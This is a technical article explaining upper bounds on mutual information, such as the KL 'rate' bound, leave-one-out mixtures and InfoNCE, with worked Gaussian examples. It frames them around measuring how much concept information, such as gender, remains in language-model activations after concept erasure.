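# Upper bounds on mutual information that need a known conditional density

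## Mutual information, and what an upper bound on it needs

Mutual information measures how much information one variable gives about another. It goes back to Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. It detects dependence of any shape, whereas a correlation coefficient detects only linear dependence. But its definition involves probability distributions that nobody can write down in most applied problems, so people work with bounds, which are guaranteed to lie below or above the true value. Lower bounds are easy to find, but upper bounds are scarcer, and the best-known ones work only when we can compute the density of one variable given the other.

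In concept erasure, the upper bound is the one that matters. When a language model reads a text T, each layer computes a long vector of numbers, and the vector at a chosen layer is the text's activation, A. Activations often encode information that the user would rather the system ignored. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives the example of a firm that screens résumés and may want the candidate's gender to play no part in the result. The concept label C is the discrete attribute to remove, and the erasure map f is the function applied to activations to remove it. The map takes only the activation as input, not the label, so it also works on unlabelled texts.

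Erasure is perfect when the mutual information between C and f(A) is zero. *MUtE* (2026) states the same condition in terms of distributions, requiring the erased activations of every class to follow the same distribution. A map that sends every text to the same constant vector also meets this condition, so a useful eraser must keep the information unrelated to C. When erasure is imperfect, we need an upper bound on how much information f(A) still carries about C.

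### Entropy, divergence and information

Entropy is the uncertainty in a variable before anyone looks at anything else:

H(C) = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, with natural logarithms it is the nat, and 1 nat is about 1.443 bits. A label that splits a dataset evenly in two has an entropy of 1 bit. A slightly uneven one, 53.7% against 46.3%, has 0.996 bits. The conditional entropy H(C|A) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who has seen the activation, and mutual information is the difference:

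I(C;A) = H(C) − H(C|A)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions p and q over the same values. KL(p || q) is the average of log(p/q) over values drawn from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are equal. It also depends on the order of p and q. For example, if p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.5), then KL(p || q) is 0.531 bits and KL(q || p) is 0.737 bits.

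For example, let X be a fair coin flip and Y a noisy report of it that agrees with X nine times in ten. Without knowing X, the two values of Y are equally likely, so its entropy is 1 bit. Given X, the probabilities are 90/10 and the entropy is 0.469 bits. The mutual information is the difference, 0.531 bits. This equals the first divergence above because mutual information is also the average over x of KL(p(y|x) || p(y)), which measures how far learning X shifts the distribution of Y.

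Processing a variable cannot increase the information it carries about another. This is the data processing inequality, I(C;f(A)) ≤ I(C;A), which holds for any deterministic or random f that has access to A but not to C. For example, if someone copies the noisy report Y and makes an independent error one time in ten, the copy agrees with the coin 82% of the time, and the information about the coin drops from 0.531 bits to 0.320.

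An erasure map therefore cannot increase the information, and neither can any later layer that receives only the erased activation. An invertible map leaves the information unchanged. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) uses this to show that the vectors of BERT, a language model from 2018, contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does. The proof makes the mild assumption that no two sentences give the same vectors.

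### What a probe can show

The usual instrument for checking an eraser is a probe, a classifier that someone trains to predict the concept label from activations. For an activation a, it outputs a probability q(c|a) for each label. Its cross-entropy is the average of −log q(c|a) at the true label, measured on examples outside its training set. Pimentel and colleagues split this figure into two parts:

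cross-entropy = H(C|A) + average over a of KL(p(c|a) || q(c|a))

The second part cannot be negative, so the cross-entropy is never below H(C|A), and it follows that

I(C;A) ≥ H(C) − cross-entropy

The gap equals the divergence between the true label probabilities and the probe's. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that one should always use the best probe available, however complex, contrary to a common view that simple probes are more trustworthy. Their probe on BERT's vectors reached a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits on English part-of-speech tags, which have an entropy of 3.61 bits, so the vectors hold at least 3.38 bits of information about the tags.

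Their Basque figures show the gap. As a baseline they probed fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. One can recover the word from BERT's vector, so by the data processing inequality BERT's vectors carry at least as much information as fastText's. Yet the probe on BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.36 bits and the probe on fastText 0.29. The BERT probe must have missed some information, and one could not tell this from its score alone. The fastText probe also did better in Finnish, Indonesian, Tamil and Turkish.

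This is a problem for erasure. A probe that does no better than guessing has a cross-entropy close to H(C), so it gives only the bound I(C;f(A)) ≥ 0, which always holds because mutual information is never negative.

A logistic probe can fail even when the activation fully determines the label. Suppose the activation has two coordinates, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label records whether the two agree. Both classes then have the same mean, so a logistic probe trained on cross-entropy predicts 50% for every input, even though the product of the two coordinates gives the label with certainty, a full bit of information. LEACE, a closed-form eraser that Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, works by making the class means equal, so it would leave this activation unchanged. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026)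 states LEACE's guarantee, which is that no linear predictor can improve on the best constant one under a convex loss. The same paper also notes that low linear leakage is not complete removal.

Real activations behave similarly. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, trained a new two-layer neural probe on activations after LEACE, across 13 language models and three concepts (sycophancy, gender and safety). Averaged over the 39 settings, the probe's accuracy was 18 to 19 percentage points higher than that of always guessing the more common label, although linear erasers were already enough to remove sycophancy. Nonlinear erasers narrow this gap but may not close it. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, took the highest accuracy among several nonlinear probes and found that, even after the best earlier method,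 it was still 8 to 14 points above chance for gender or race.

The most controlled evidence comes from a toy network. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained a small autoencoder to suppress a feature they had planted in its inputs. The AUROC of a linear probe for the feature fell to 0.51, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking, but gradient-boosted trees on the same hidden state still reached 0.72. In each of these studies a more flexible probe raised the lower bound, and we cannot tell from the scores whether another probe would raise it again.

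That holds for the strongest results as well. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) aim for I(C;f(A)) = 0 but measure success by probe accuracy. Their probe predicts gender from BERT's erased activations with about 56% accuracy, where always guessing the more common label gives 53.7%. The label has 0.996 bits of entropy, and a guess with a 44% error rate leaves at most 0.990 bits of uncertainty, so the erased activations carry at least 0.006 bits about gender. The accuracy alone does not rule out any value from there up to 0.996 bits.

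### The free upper bound

The top of that range is itself an upper bound. A discrete label cannot have negative uncertainty left, so H(C|A) ≥ 0 and

I(C;A) ≤ H(C)

This bound needs only the label frequencies, not activations, a probe or a density. It is 1 bit for a balanced binary label and would be 4.8 bits for a label with 28 equally common values.

Any other upper bound is useful only if it is lower than the label's entropy, H(C). An activation can carry a lot of information about its text, and a bound of 30 bits on that information could be a good one yet be no help in bounding the information about a one-bit label. The data processing inequality does not help by itself either. It guarantees that the activation carries no more information about the label after erasure than before, but for a concept worth erasing, the original activation often comes close to determining the label. *Fundamental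 Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* assumes that the activations of different groups never overlap, in which case I(C;A) equals H(C) exactly.

How far below 1 bit the bound must be depends on the use, but bits can be translated into accuracy. For a balanced binary label, an upper bound of 0.1 bits means that no predictor can be right more than 68.4% of the time. At 0.01 bits the limit is 55.9%. These limits hold even for probes that nobody has thought of yet. By the data processing inequality, they also hold for any later part of the network that gets its input from f(A) alone. A guarantee against linear probes does not carry forward in this way. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* notes that a downstream model may still infer the concept indirectly from other information that the eraser preserved.

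### Two factorisations, two unknowns

To get below H(C) one has to go back to the definition. For a general pair X and Y, there are two ways to write the mutual information as an average log ratio:

I(X;Y) = E[log p(x|y) / p(x)] = E[log p(y|x) / p(y)]

Here E is the average over pairs (x, y) drawn from their joint distribution. The second form divides a conditional density by the marginal density p(y), which is the distribution of Y averaged over all X. If one of these densities is unknown, a substitute q can replace it, and the direction of the error depends on which one q replaces.

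This is because, on average, the true density gives the data a higher log probability than any other density does. Replacing the marginal p(y) with q(y) therefore lowers the average log of the denominator and raises the estimate by KL(p(y) || q(y)), while replacing the conditional p(y|x) with q(y|x) lowers the average log of the numerator and lowers the estimate by the average of KL(p(y|x) || q(y|x)) over x.

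The noisy coin example, where the true mutual information is 0.531 bits, shows both effects. With the correct conditional but a 70/30 marginal instead of 50/50, the formula gives 0.657 bits. With the correct marginal but a conditional that assumes the report agrees with the coin 80% of the time rather than 90%, it gives 0.478 bits. If both densities are substitutes, the two errors have opposite signs, so the result is not guaranteed to be an upper or lower bound.

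*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) sets out this asymmetry, which explains why lower bounds are so much more common. A probe gives one such lower bound. For a concept label c, the first form is E[log p(c|a) / p(c)]. We can get the denominator by counting label frequencies, so the only unknown is the numerator, p(c|a), which the probe approximates. Better training moves the estimate closer to the true mutual information, but always from below.

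An upper bound needs the other form, E[log(p(a|c) / p(a))], with an exact p(a|c). This is the class-conditional density, the distribution of activations among texts with label c. If we knew this density for both values of a binary label, we could compute the marginal p(a) as the average of the two, weighted by the label frequencies. We could then estimate I(C;A) directly and would hardly need a bound. The marginal is hard to compute when X has very many values, as when X is the text itself and p(a) is an average over every text that could occur.

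### Evaluating a density and sampling from it

These bounds require a known p(y|x), meaning that we can compute its value for any y and x. For a standard normal distribution, the density formula gives 0.399 at zero and 0.0044 at three. Being able to sample from p(y|x) means only that we can draw values of Y for a given x. Textbook examples often allow both, but in practice we may be able to do only one.

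The outer average in the formulas above needs only samples, but taking it requires computing the log ratio at each sampled point, and samples are often not enough for that. For a coin or a die, one can estimate the probabilities by counting how often each value comes up. Counting fails for the data of Avitan and colleagues, who had 7,200 training activations per language-model setting, in spaces of 768 to 5,376 dimensions. Essentially no two activations coincide in such a space, so the count at any given point is one or, far more often, zero. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* also treats mutual information as too hard to estimate from finite samples and uses theoretical limits on it instead.

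It is easy to sample activations from p(a|c), for example by running biographies of women through the network, but nobody can evaluate p(a|c). For a deterministic network, there is not even a usable density to evaluate.

Poole and colleagues had in mind a different kind of network, one that is random by design. The network maps an input x to a mean and a variance, and Y is drawn from the Gaussian with that mean and variance. This gives log p(y|x) a simple formula in any number of dimensions. The marginal p(y), which averages that Gaussian over every possible x, still has no formula, and the KL bound replaces only this term.

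## The KL bound with an approximate marginal

We are free to choose the density q(y) that replaces the marginal, as long as we can compute it at any point.

### Derivation

The log ratio that mutual information averages splits into two parts if we multiply and divide by q(y) inside the logarithm:

log [p(y|x) / p(y)] = log [p(y|x) / q(y)] − log [p(y) / q(y)]

Now average both sides over the joint distribution of X and Y. The last term does not involve x, so its average runs over y alone, which makes it KL(p(y) || q(y)). The result is an exact identity:

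I(X;Y) = E[log p(y|x) / q(y)] − KL(p(y) || q(y))

The first term on the right contains only densities that we can compute. The second contains the unknown p(y), but a KL divergence is never negative, so leaving it out can only raise the total:

I(X;Y) ≤ E[log p(y|x) / q(y)] = R

For a fixed x, the average log ratio is KL(p(y|x) || q(y)), so R is the average of that divergence over x.

The gap between R and the true mutual information is KL(p(y) || q(y)), the term we dropped. It is zero only when q equals p. In the noisy coin example with the 70/30 marginal, R is too high by 0.126 bits.

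The probabilities in q must sum (or integrate) to 1. If q gave weight 1 to each of the coin's two reports, the formula would return −0.469 bits, far below the true value. If q is zero at values Y can take, the bound is infinite, which is correct but uninformative.

### How the bound became the "rate"

In machine learning, the trick of dropping a KL divergence goes back to *The IM Algorithm* (Barber and Agakov, 2003), which applied it to noisy channels. That paper gives a lower bound, with a substitute for p(x|y), and identifies the entropy of the mixture p(y) as the main obstacle to computing mutual information directly. Poole and colleagues also credit Barber and Agakov with the upper bound. Information theorists had used the upper bound long before, and *Evaluating Lossy Compression Rates of Deep Generative Models* (2020) points out that it appears in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm of 1972,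 a numerical method for finding the limits of communication and compression.

The bound came into wide use with the variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). An encoder network maps each data point x to a Gaussian distribution over codes, and a decoder network tries to reconstruct x from a code drawn from that Gaussian. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus the KL divergence from the encoder's Gaussian to a standard normal distribution. Kingma and Welling described the KL term as a regulariser that keeps the codes close to the standard normal. Averaged over the data, this term is R with the standard normal as q. Hoffman and Johnson showed in 2016 that it splits into the mutual information and the gap. *Exact Rate-Distortion in Autoencoders via Echo Noise* (2019) builds on their split to treat the autoencoder as a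 form of lossy compression.

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, used the bound to limit information. They trained a classifier with a random hidden layer and a penalty of R times a weight β, so that the layer would discard information not needed to predict the label. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the classifier's error was 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for an unregularised network. Poole and colleagues mention a use of the same penalty that is closer to erasure, in which Moyer and others (2018) limit information to keep protected attributes out of a representation.

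The name "rate" comes from coding. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, explain it as the number of excess bits one pays to encode samples of Y with a code designed for q. They set it beside the distortion D, which is the decoder's average reconstruction error in nats, and the entropy H of the data:

H − D ≤ I(X;Y) ≤ R

The usual training loss of an autoencoder is D + R, so two models can have the same loss while one stores a lot about its input and the other almost nothing. The paper shows this with a toy example in which a hidden binary variable carries 0.5 nats of information about each observation. Ordinary training reproduced the data's distribution almost perfectly, but with a rate of 0.0002 nats. Training towards a target rate of 0.5 nats reached 0.4999 and recovered the two hidden clusters. The rate is an upper bound on the information the code carries about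 the input, so no decoder could extract more than 0.0002 nats from the code that ordinary training produced.

### A binary label in Gaussian noise

A smaller example will serve for the rest of the bounds as well. A balanced label C is +1 or −1, and we send it as

Y = Cμ + noise

where the noise is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Given the label c, Y follows N(cμ, σ²), the normal distribution with mean cμ and variance σ², so the conditional is known. The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR = μ²/σ², measures how far apart the two classes lie compared with the spread inside each. The marginal is the average of two bell curves, simple enough to integrate numerically. At SNR 1 the true information is 0.486 bits and at SNR 4 it is 0.913, out of the label's 1 bit.

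For a Gaussian q the bound has a closed form, because the KL divergence between two Gaussians does:

KL(N(m₁, s₁²) || N(m₂, s₂²)) = ln(s₂/s₁) + [s₁² + (m₁ − m₂)²] / (2s₂²) − 1/2 nats

*eXact-Prior Variational Autoencoder (X-VAE)* (2026) gives a short proof of the formula. The log ratio of the two densities contains the squared distances from y to m₁ and m₂. When y comes from the first Gaussian, these distances average s₁² and s₁² + (m₁ − m₂)², and substituting these averages gives the result. *KL Divergence Between Gaussians* (Muñoz and Ramele, 2026) extends the derivation to many uncorrelated dimensions, where the divergences of the separate coordinates add up.

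Now let q be N(0, τ²). The two labels differ only in the sign of the mean, so the divergence is the same for both, and the bound is

R = ln(τ/σ) + (σ² + μ²) / (2τ²) − 1/2 nats

If we set τ to the noise level σ, R is SNR/2 nats. R is smallest when τ² = σ² + μ², the actual variance of Y, which gives R = ½ ln(1 + SNR). The table gives both values in bits.

| SNR | True information | q with Y's own variance | q = N(0, σ²) |
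|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.072 |
| 1 | 0.486 | 0.500 | 0.721 |
| 4 | 0.913 | 1.161 | 2.885 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 3.329 | 72.1 |

When the signal is weak, the two bell curves overlap so much that their average is nearly Gaussian, and the better bound is almost exact. At SNR 4 both bounds are higher than H(C) = 1 bit, which is already an upper bound on the information. Even the better one reaches 1 bit at SNR 3, where the true information is 0.845 bits.

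### Choosing the marginal

**A fixed standard normal.** The simplest q is N(0, I), which has mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate, no correlations, and no parameters to fit. For an encoder with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ² in coordinate i, the divergence is ½ Σ(μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²) nats. Kingma and Welling used this q, as did the 2016 paper by Alemi and colleagues. *Hyper-VIB* (2025), which applies the information bottleneck to communication systems, uses it too.

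The drawback is that the bound then depends on the units of Y, whereas mutual information does not. In the label example at SNR 1, the standard normal gives a bound of 0.72 bits when μ = σ = 1. If the same signal is recorded on a scale ten times larger, so that μ = σ = 10, the bound is 140 bits. On a scale ten times smaller than the original, with μ = σ = 0.1, it is 2.6 bits, although the label is equally easy to guess in all three cases.

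The gap does less harm in training than in measurement because it is part of the loss, so an encoder in training learns to produce codes whose distribution resembles q. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020) propose another upper bound in *CLUB* and call the standard normal too strong an assumption. On the MNIST classifier, however, their bound gave an error of 1.12% with the same known conditional, against 1.13% for the KL bound. If the network is already trained and fixed, its codes cannot adapt, so q has to move towards them instead. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) notes that a fixed prior rules out reducing the divergence by moving the prior towards the codes.

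**A moment-matched Gaussian.** The natural next step is to give q the mean and covariance of Y. This is the best Gaussian choice, because the average of log q(y) for a Gaussian q depends on Y only through those two quantities. With correlated coordinates we need the general formula, which *Unsupervised Clustering of Roman Potsherds via Variational Autoencoders* (2022) writes out for n dimensions:

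KL = ½ [ln(|Σ₂| / |Σ₁|) − n + tr(Σ₂⁻¹Σ₁) + (m₂ − m₁)ᵀ Σ₂⁻¹ (m₂ − m₁)]

Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices, |Σ| is a determinant and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. If q has exactly the mean and covariance of Y, the sum of the last two terms averages to n over all x and cancels the −n. The bound becomes half the average of ln(|Σ_Y| / |Σ_x|), where Σ_Y is the covariance of Y and Σ_x is the covariance of Y given x. It compares the volume that all the codes fill to the volume that the noise fills for a single input.

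The covariance matrix is hard to estimate. In 768 dimensions it has 295,296 separate entries, and the erasure experiments of Avitan and colleagues had 7,200 training activations. Even with unlimited data, matching the mean and covariance doesn't guarantee that q is a good approximation. *Variance Loss in Variational Autoencoders* (2020) warns that a distribution can have the mean and variance of a standard normal and still be very far from one. This happens in the label example at SNR 100, where the distribution has two narrow spikes and almost nothing between them, but q peaks in the middle.

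**A learned density.** A more flexible q can follow such shapes. A normalising flow passes Gaussian noise through a chain of invertible functions and keeps track of how much each one stretches the space, so that we can still compute the density of what comes out. An autoregressive model predicts each coordinate from the earlier ones and multiplies the predicted densities. Either can learn from samples of Y alone. We can write the bound as

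R = E[log p(y|x)] − E[log q(y)]

and only the second part depends on q, so any improvement in the average log-density that q gives to Y lowers the bound by the same amount. A better probe raises a lower bound, and here a better q lowers an upper one. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (2021) states where the improvement ends: the gap that remains is the divergence from p(y) to the closest member of the family of densities we are searching, and it is zero if the family contains p(y).

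The divergence usually no longer has a closed form, so we have to average log ratios over samples. These should be fresh samples, since a flexible q can memorise the ones it learned from. Cheng and colleagues also object that learning q is a density estimation problem, which is hard when Y has many dimensions. I would expect a more flexible q to help, but a 2017 paper by Alemi and colleagues found no systematic trend from simpler to more complex marginals in autoencoders. It compared a fixed Gaussian, an autoregressive flow and a learned mixture as q, across 12 architectures and 209 training runs on MNIST. The encoders were trained along with q, so the result may not carry over to codes that are already fixed.

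**A learned mixture.** The ideal q is p(y), which is the average of the known conditionals p(y|x) over all x. In the label example, a mixture of N(μ, σ²) and N(−μ, σ²) is the true marginal, and the gap disappears at every SNR. For a dataset of N points, the mixture has N components. *VAE with a VampPrior* (Tomczak and Welling, 2017) avoids this mixture because it overfits and takes too much computation. The VampPrior is instead a mixture of K conditionals, with K much smaller than N, evaluated at artificial inputs that are trained along with the network.

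A mixture takes more computation at each step than a single Gaussian. One evaluation of q requires K conditional densities, and *Variational Autoencoder with Implicit Optimal Priors* (2018) notes that the KL term needs sampling. *Hierarchical VAE with a Diffusion-based VampPrior* (2024) states that a mixture over all N points needs an infeasible amount of memory once N is in the tens or hundreds of thousands. *VampPrior Unleashed* (2026) reports a weakness in how the VampPrior approximates the full mixture, although models that use it often give the data a higher likelihood than models with other priors. The leave-one-out bound skips the learning and builds the mixture directly from the other samples in a batch.

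### Why a valid bound can be useless

R is a valid upper bound for any choice of q, but a valid bound can be too loose to be useful, such as a bound of 72 bits for a one-bit label. The moment-matched bound fails at high SNR because a single Gaussian q cannot capture the label's 1-bit limit, which has little to do with careless fitting. The bound equals ½ ln(1 + SNR), the information Y would provide about a Gaussian signal with the same variance as the label. A Gaussian signal can take infinitely many values, so a cleaner channel always reveals more about it, whereas a binary label contains at most 1 bit.

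High dimension makes this worse, because small errors in q add up across coordinates. Suppose Y has 768 independent coordinates of pure noise, each with standard deviation 1, and q has the right mean but a standard deviation of 1.1 in each. The error adds 0.012 bits per coordinate to the bound, which would be negligible in one dimension. Over all 768 coordinates, the bound is about 9.5 bits, although the true mutual information is zero.

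The MNIST experiments in the 2017 paper show a gap of this kind in a trained model. One autoencoder with a VampPrior marginal, trained with a small weight of 0.1 on the rate, had a rate of 156 nats. The same paper's best model gives an upper bound of about 80.2 nats on the entropy of the images, and a code's information about an image cannot exceed that entropy. The gap was therefore at least about 76 nats, even with a learned mixture as q. The paper suggests that its marginals may have been too weak at high rates and calls for better ones.

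We can see that gap only because there was a separate limit to compare R with. Usually there is none, and we can't tell from R alone how much of it is information and how much is error in q. In the 2016 classifier, the best results came where the bound on the information about the image was between 10 and 100 bits, but naming one of ten digits takes at most 3.3 bits. The rest could be real information about handwriting, or the effect of a standard normal that fits the codes badly.

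## Leave-one-out and mixture marginals

We cannot average the known conditionals over every possible x, but we can average them over a sample, and the data we are measuring already contain one. Suppose we draw a batch of K pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (x_K, y_K), independently from the joint distribution. For each pair i, the leave-one-out bound uses the average of the other pairs' conditionals as the marginal:

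q_i(y) = [1/(K − 1)] Σ_{j≠i} p(y|x_j)

The log ratio is the same as in the KL bound, and we average it over the batch:

I(X;Y) ≤ E[(1/K) Σ_i log p(y_i|x_i) / q_i(y_i)]

Poole and colleagues proposed this bound in 2019. It has no parameters to train, and the only choice is K. Unlike the value of the bound that uses a standard normal, its value doesn't depend on the units of Y, because multiplying Y by ten shrinks the densities in the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

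### Why leaving one out gives an upper bound

When the other K − 1 values of x are held fixed, q_i is an average of densities that each integrate to 1, so it is itself a fixed density. Because the pairs are independent, fixing those values does not change the distribution of (x_i, y_i). The derivation of the KL bound therefore applies unchanged, and the log ratio averaged over (x_i, y_i) equals I(X;Y) + KL(p(y) || q_i(y)). This is at least I(X;Y) for every set of other samples, so it is still at least I(X;Y) after averaging over those sets.

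*CLOOB* (Fürst, Rumetshofer et al., 2021) gives a second proof that explains where the error comes from. Averaged over batches, q_i(y) equals p(y). But the bound uses log q_i(y), and by Jensen's inequality the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. So log q_i(y) is too low on average, and subtracting it makes the result too high.

The same inequality shows that the bound cannot rise as K grows. An average over ten conditionals equals the average of the ten averages we get by dropping one conditional at a time, so the expected logarithm of a ten-conditional mixture is at least as high as that of a nine-conditional mixture.

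In the label example, with the smallest possible batch of two samples, the leave-one-out mixture is a single Gaussian, the one for the other sample's label. Half the time the two labels agree and the log ratio is exactly 0. Otherwise its average is the KL divergence between N(μ, σ²) and N(−μ, σ²), which is (2μ)²/(2σ²) = 2·SNR nats. Averaging the two cases gives a bound of SNR nats. At SNR 1 that is 1.44 bits, about three times the true 0.486 bits and more than the label's entropy of 1 bit.

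Half of these two-sample batches give zero, which is below the true information. The inequality holds for the average over batches, but the value from a single batch can be too low.

CLUB, the bound of Cheng and colleagues, is equivalent to the leave-one-out bound with K = 2. Both subtract the average of log p(y|x) over mismatched pairs from its average over matched pairs. With the true conditional, CLUB is therefore the loosest member of the leave-one-out family.

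### InfoNCE with the known conditional

If we leave each sample's own conditional in the denominator, the marginal becomes the average over the whole batch:

m(y) = (1/K) Σ_j p(y|x_j)

I(X;Y) ≥ E[(1/K) Σ_i log p(y_i|x_i) / m(y_i)]

This is InfoNCE, which van den Oord and others introduced in 2018 as a training loss for neural networks. It usually replaces p(y|x) with a learned score, called the critic. Poole and colleagues proved that InfoNCE is a lower bound on mutual information for any critic and pointed out that log p(y|x) is an optimal critic, so we can use it when we know the conditional density.

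The derivation of the KL bound does not work here, because m contains x_i and so depends on the sample we are evaluating. To see the direction of the error, fix all K values of x. Multiplying and dividing by m inside the logarithm splits the mutual information into two parts:

I(X;Y) = E[(1/K) Σ_i KL(p(y|x_i) || m(y))] + E[KL(m(y) || p(y))]

The first part is InfoNCE. The second is never negative, so dropping it gives a lower bound. The leave-one-out gap is KL(p(y) || q_i(y)), which has the true marginal in the first position, while the InfoNCE gap has it in the second.

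InfoNCE cannot exceed log K. The average m(y_i) includes p(y_i|x_i) with weight 1/K, so it is at least p(y_i|x_i)/K, and the ratio is at most K. The formula also describes a guessing game. Someone draws K values of x, picks one at random, generates a y from it, and shows us y and all K candidates. InfoNCE with the known conditional equals the information that y gives about which candidate it came from, and a choice among K candidates contains at most log K. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) shows that the learned version's objective is a tight lower bound on a K-way generalisation of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and that there is a gap between this divergence and mutual information.

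Poole and colleagues tested InfoNCE with the true conditional on pairs of correlated 20-dimensional Gaussian vectors, for which the true information has a formula. When the true information was 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 nats, InfoNCE returned 1.9, 3.3, 4.2, 4.6 and 4.8. The estimates level off because the batch is too small, even though the conditional is exact.

The leave-one-out bound has no such limit because its denominator can get arbitrarily close to zero. Fürst and colleagues write the InfoNCE ratio as a/(a + b) and the leave-one-out ratio as a/b, where a is the score of the matched pair and b is the total score of the mismatched pairs. As b shrinks toward zero, a/(a + b) approaches 1 while a/b keeps growing.

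At SNR 1 the two bounds close in on the label example from both sides:

| Batch size K | InfoNCE, bits | Leave-one-out, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.243 | 1.443 |
| 4 | 0.374 | 0.760 |
| 32 | 0.473 | 0.499 |
| 128 | 0.483 | 0.489 |

The true value is 0.486. Once K is moderately large, both gaps shrink roughly in proportion to 1/K, so going from 32 samples to 128 cuts each from about 0.013 bits to about 0.003. Poole and colleagues call the pair a sandwich, and neither bound needs a learned distribution.

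### How many samples it takes

The label example is easy because its mutual information is less than half a bit. A mixture approximates p(y) well at a point y only if some of the sampled x's could plausibly have produced that y. The higher the mutual information, the rarer such x's are. Roughly a fraction e^(−I) of all x's could plausibly have produced a typical y, where I is the mutual information in nats, so the batch needs at least on the order of e^I samples, which is about 22,000 at 10 nats.

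With far fewer samples, the leave-one-out value can be much too high. For the correlated Gaussians at 10 nats, the two-sample value is 20(e − 1), or about 34 nats. Poole and colleagues found that the bound has large bias and large variance when the batch is too small. They also concluded that no method they considered has both low bias and low variance when the information is large and the batch is small.

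The variance comes from rare events, which the label example shows at high SNR. At SNR 100 the label is almost perfectly readable from Y and the true information is 1.000 bits. Take a batch of 11. One time in 1,024, all ten other samples have the opposite label from sample i, and then the average log ratio is 200 nats, or about 289 bits. These cases add 0.28 bits to the bound, which comes to 1.36 bits in total. Someone who averages a few hundred ratios will probably see none of these cases and report about 1.08 bits. Someone who does see one will report a figure roughly a bit higher. (With K = 2 the bound is 144 bits, far worse than the 3.3 bits from a moment-matched Gaussian. A batch of 11 is already enough to beat the Gaussian.)

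Computation also grows with the square of the batch size, because the bound needs the conditional density of every y given every x in the batch. A batch of 128 takes 16,384 evaluations. Cheng and colleagues timed several estimators on batches of 32 to 512, and leave-one-out took the longest. They also note that drawing a single random mismatched pair for each sample speeds up CLUB without changing its expected value, but that the logarithm of a sum prevents this for leave-one-out. Averaging over fewer of the other samples still gives a valid upper bound, but it is the looser bound for the smaller K.

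When the conditional is fixed and we only want to measure information, we can draw a large reference set of x's once, keep it separate from the evaluation pairs, and use the mixture of their conditionals as q for every pair. This is the KL bound with a fixed marginal, so the same proof applies, and the reference set can be as large as computing resources allow.

### The MNIST comparison

In training, the batch has to be small and the conditional changes at every step. Cheng and colleagues tested the bounds under these conditions on the MNIST classifier with the information penalty, where p(y|x) is known because the encoder is Gaussian. The code had 256 dimensions and the batch size was 100.

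Models trained with the KL bound and CLUB reached almost the same error, 1.13% and 1.12%. Training with the leave-one-out bound failed, which the paper attributes to numerical instability. InfoNCE is a lower bound, so minimizing it does not guarantee that the mutual information falls, but training with it still worked and reached an error of 1.24%.

With the true conditional and a batch of 100, leave-one-out is tighter in expectation than CLUB, which is the loosest case of the same bound, so tightness did not decide the outcome. A plausible cause of leave-one-out's failure is the number of dimensions. If two codes lie one noise standard deviation apart in each of 256 coordinates, the log ratio between their conditionals averages 128 nats. The density ratio, e^(−128), is about 10^(−56), too small for a 32-bit floating-point number. If every term in the denominator rounds to zero, the bound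 is infinite. Working with logarithms throughout avoids the zeros, but the values remain large and depend mostly on the one or two nearest codes in the batch. CLUB averages the log ratios and never takes the logarithm of a sum, and Cheng and colleagues attribute its stability to this form.

The leave-one-out bound did work in an experiment by Poole and colleagues, where it had an easier job. They wanted a code for images of simple white shapes whose coordinates were statistically independent. The dependence among the coordinates, known as total correlation, equals the sum of the information that each coordinate carries about the image minus the information that all of them carry together:

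TC(Y) = Σ_i I(X;Y_i) − I(X;Y)

An upper bound on TC therefore needs upper bounds on the individual terms and a lower bound on the last one. They used leave-one-out for the individual terms, each of which involves a single coordinate, where codes from different images overlap much more than in 256 dimensions. The trained code captured the position and scale of the shapes but not their rotation.

Some people use the leave-one-out formula purely as a training loss, without a known conditional. Fürst and colleagues even maximise it, to train a model that matches images with captions. They state that the formula is no longer an upper bound on mutual information when the score is a neural network. The gradient of InfoNCE is scaled by one minus the probability the model gives to the correct pair, so it shrinks as the model becomes confident about a match, while the leave-one-out gradient does not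 shrink this way.

Such losses often omit the factor 1/(K − 1). *Data-Centric Learning from Unlabeled Graphs with Diffusion Model* (Liu, Inae and colleagues, 2023) omits it in a loss meant to make generated molecules differ from the originals. The factor is constant, so omitting it doesn't affect training, but the resulting value is too low by log(K − 1). In the label example with 32 samples, the loss would be −4.46 bits instead of 0.499.

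### Other ways to build the mixture

Poole and colleagues credit Chen and others (2018) with the idea of approximating p(y) by the average conditional density over a minibatch. Chen and others used it to reduce the dependence among the coordinates of an autoencoder's code. Poole and colleagues object that this minimises a lower bound on the dependence, and the bound can fall while the true dependence stays the same.

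**Learned pseudo-inputs.** The VampPrior of Tomczak and Welling trains its inputs instead of sampling them, so it can need fewer components. In the label example, two are enough for the exact marginal, while a random batch of 128 leaves a gap of 0.003 bits.

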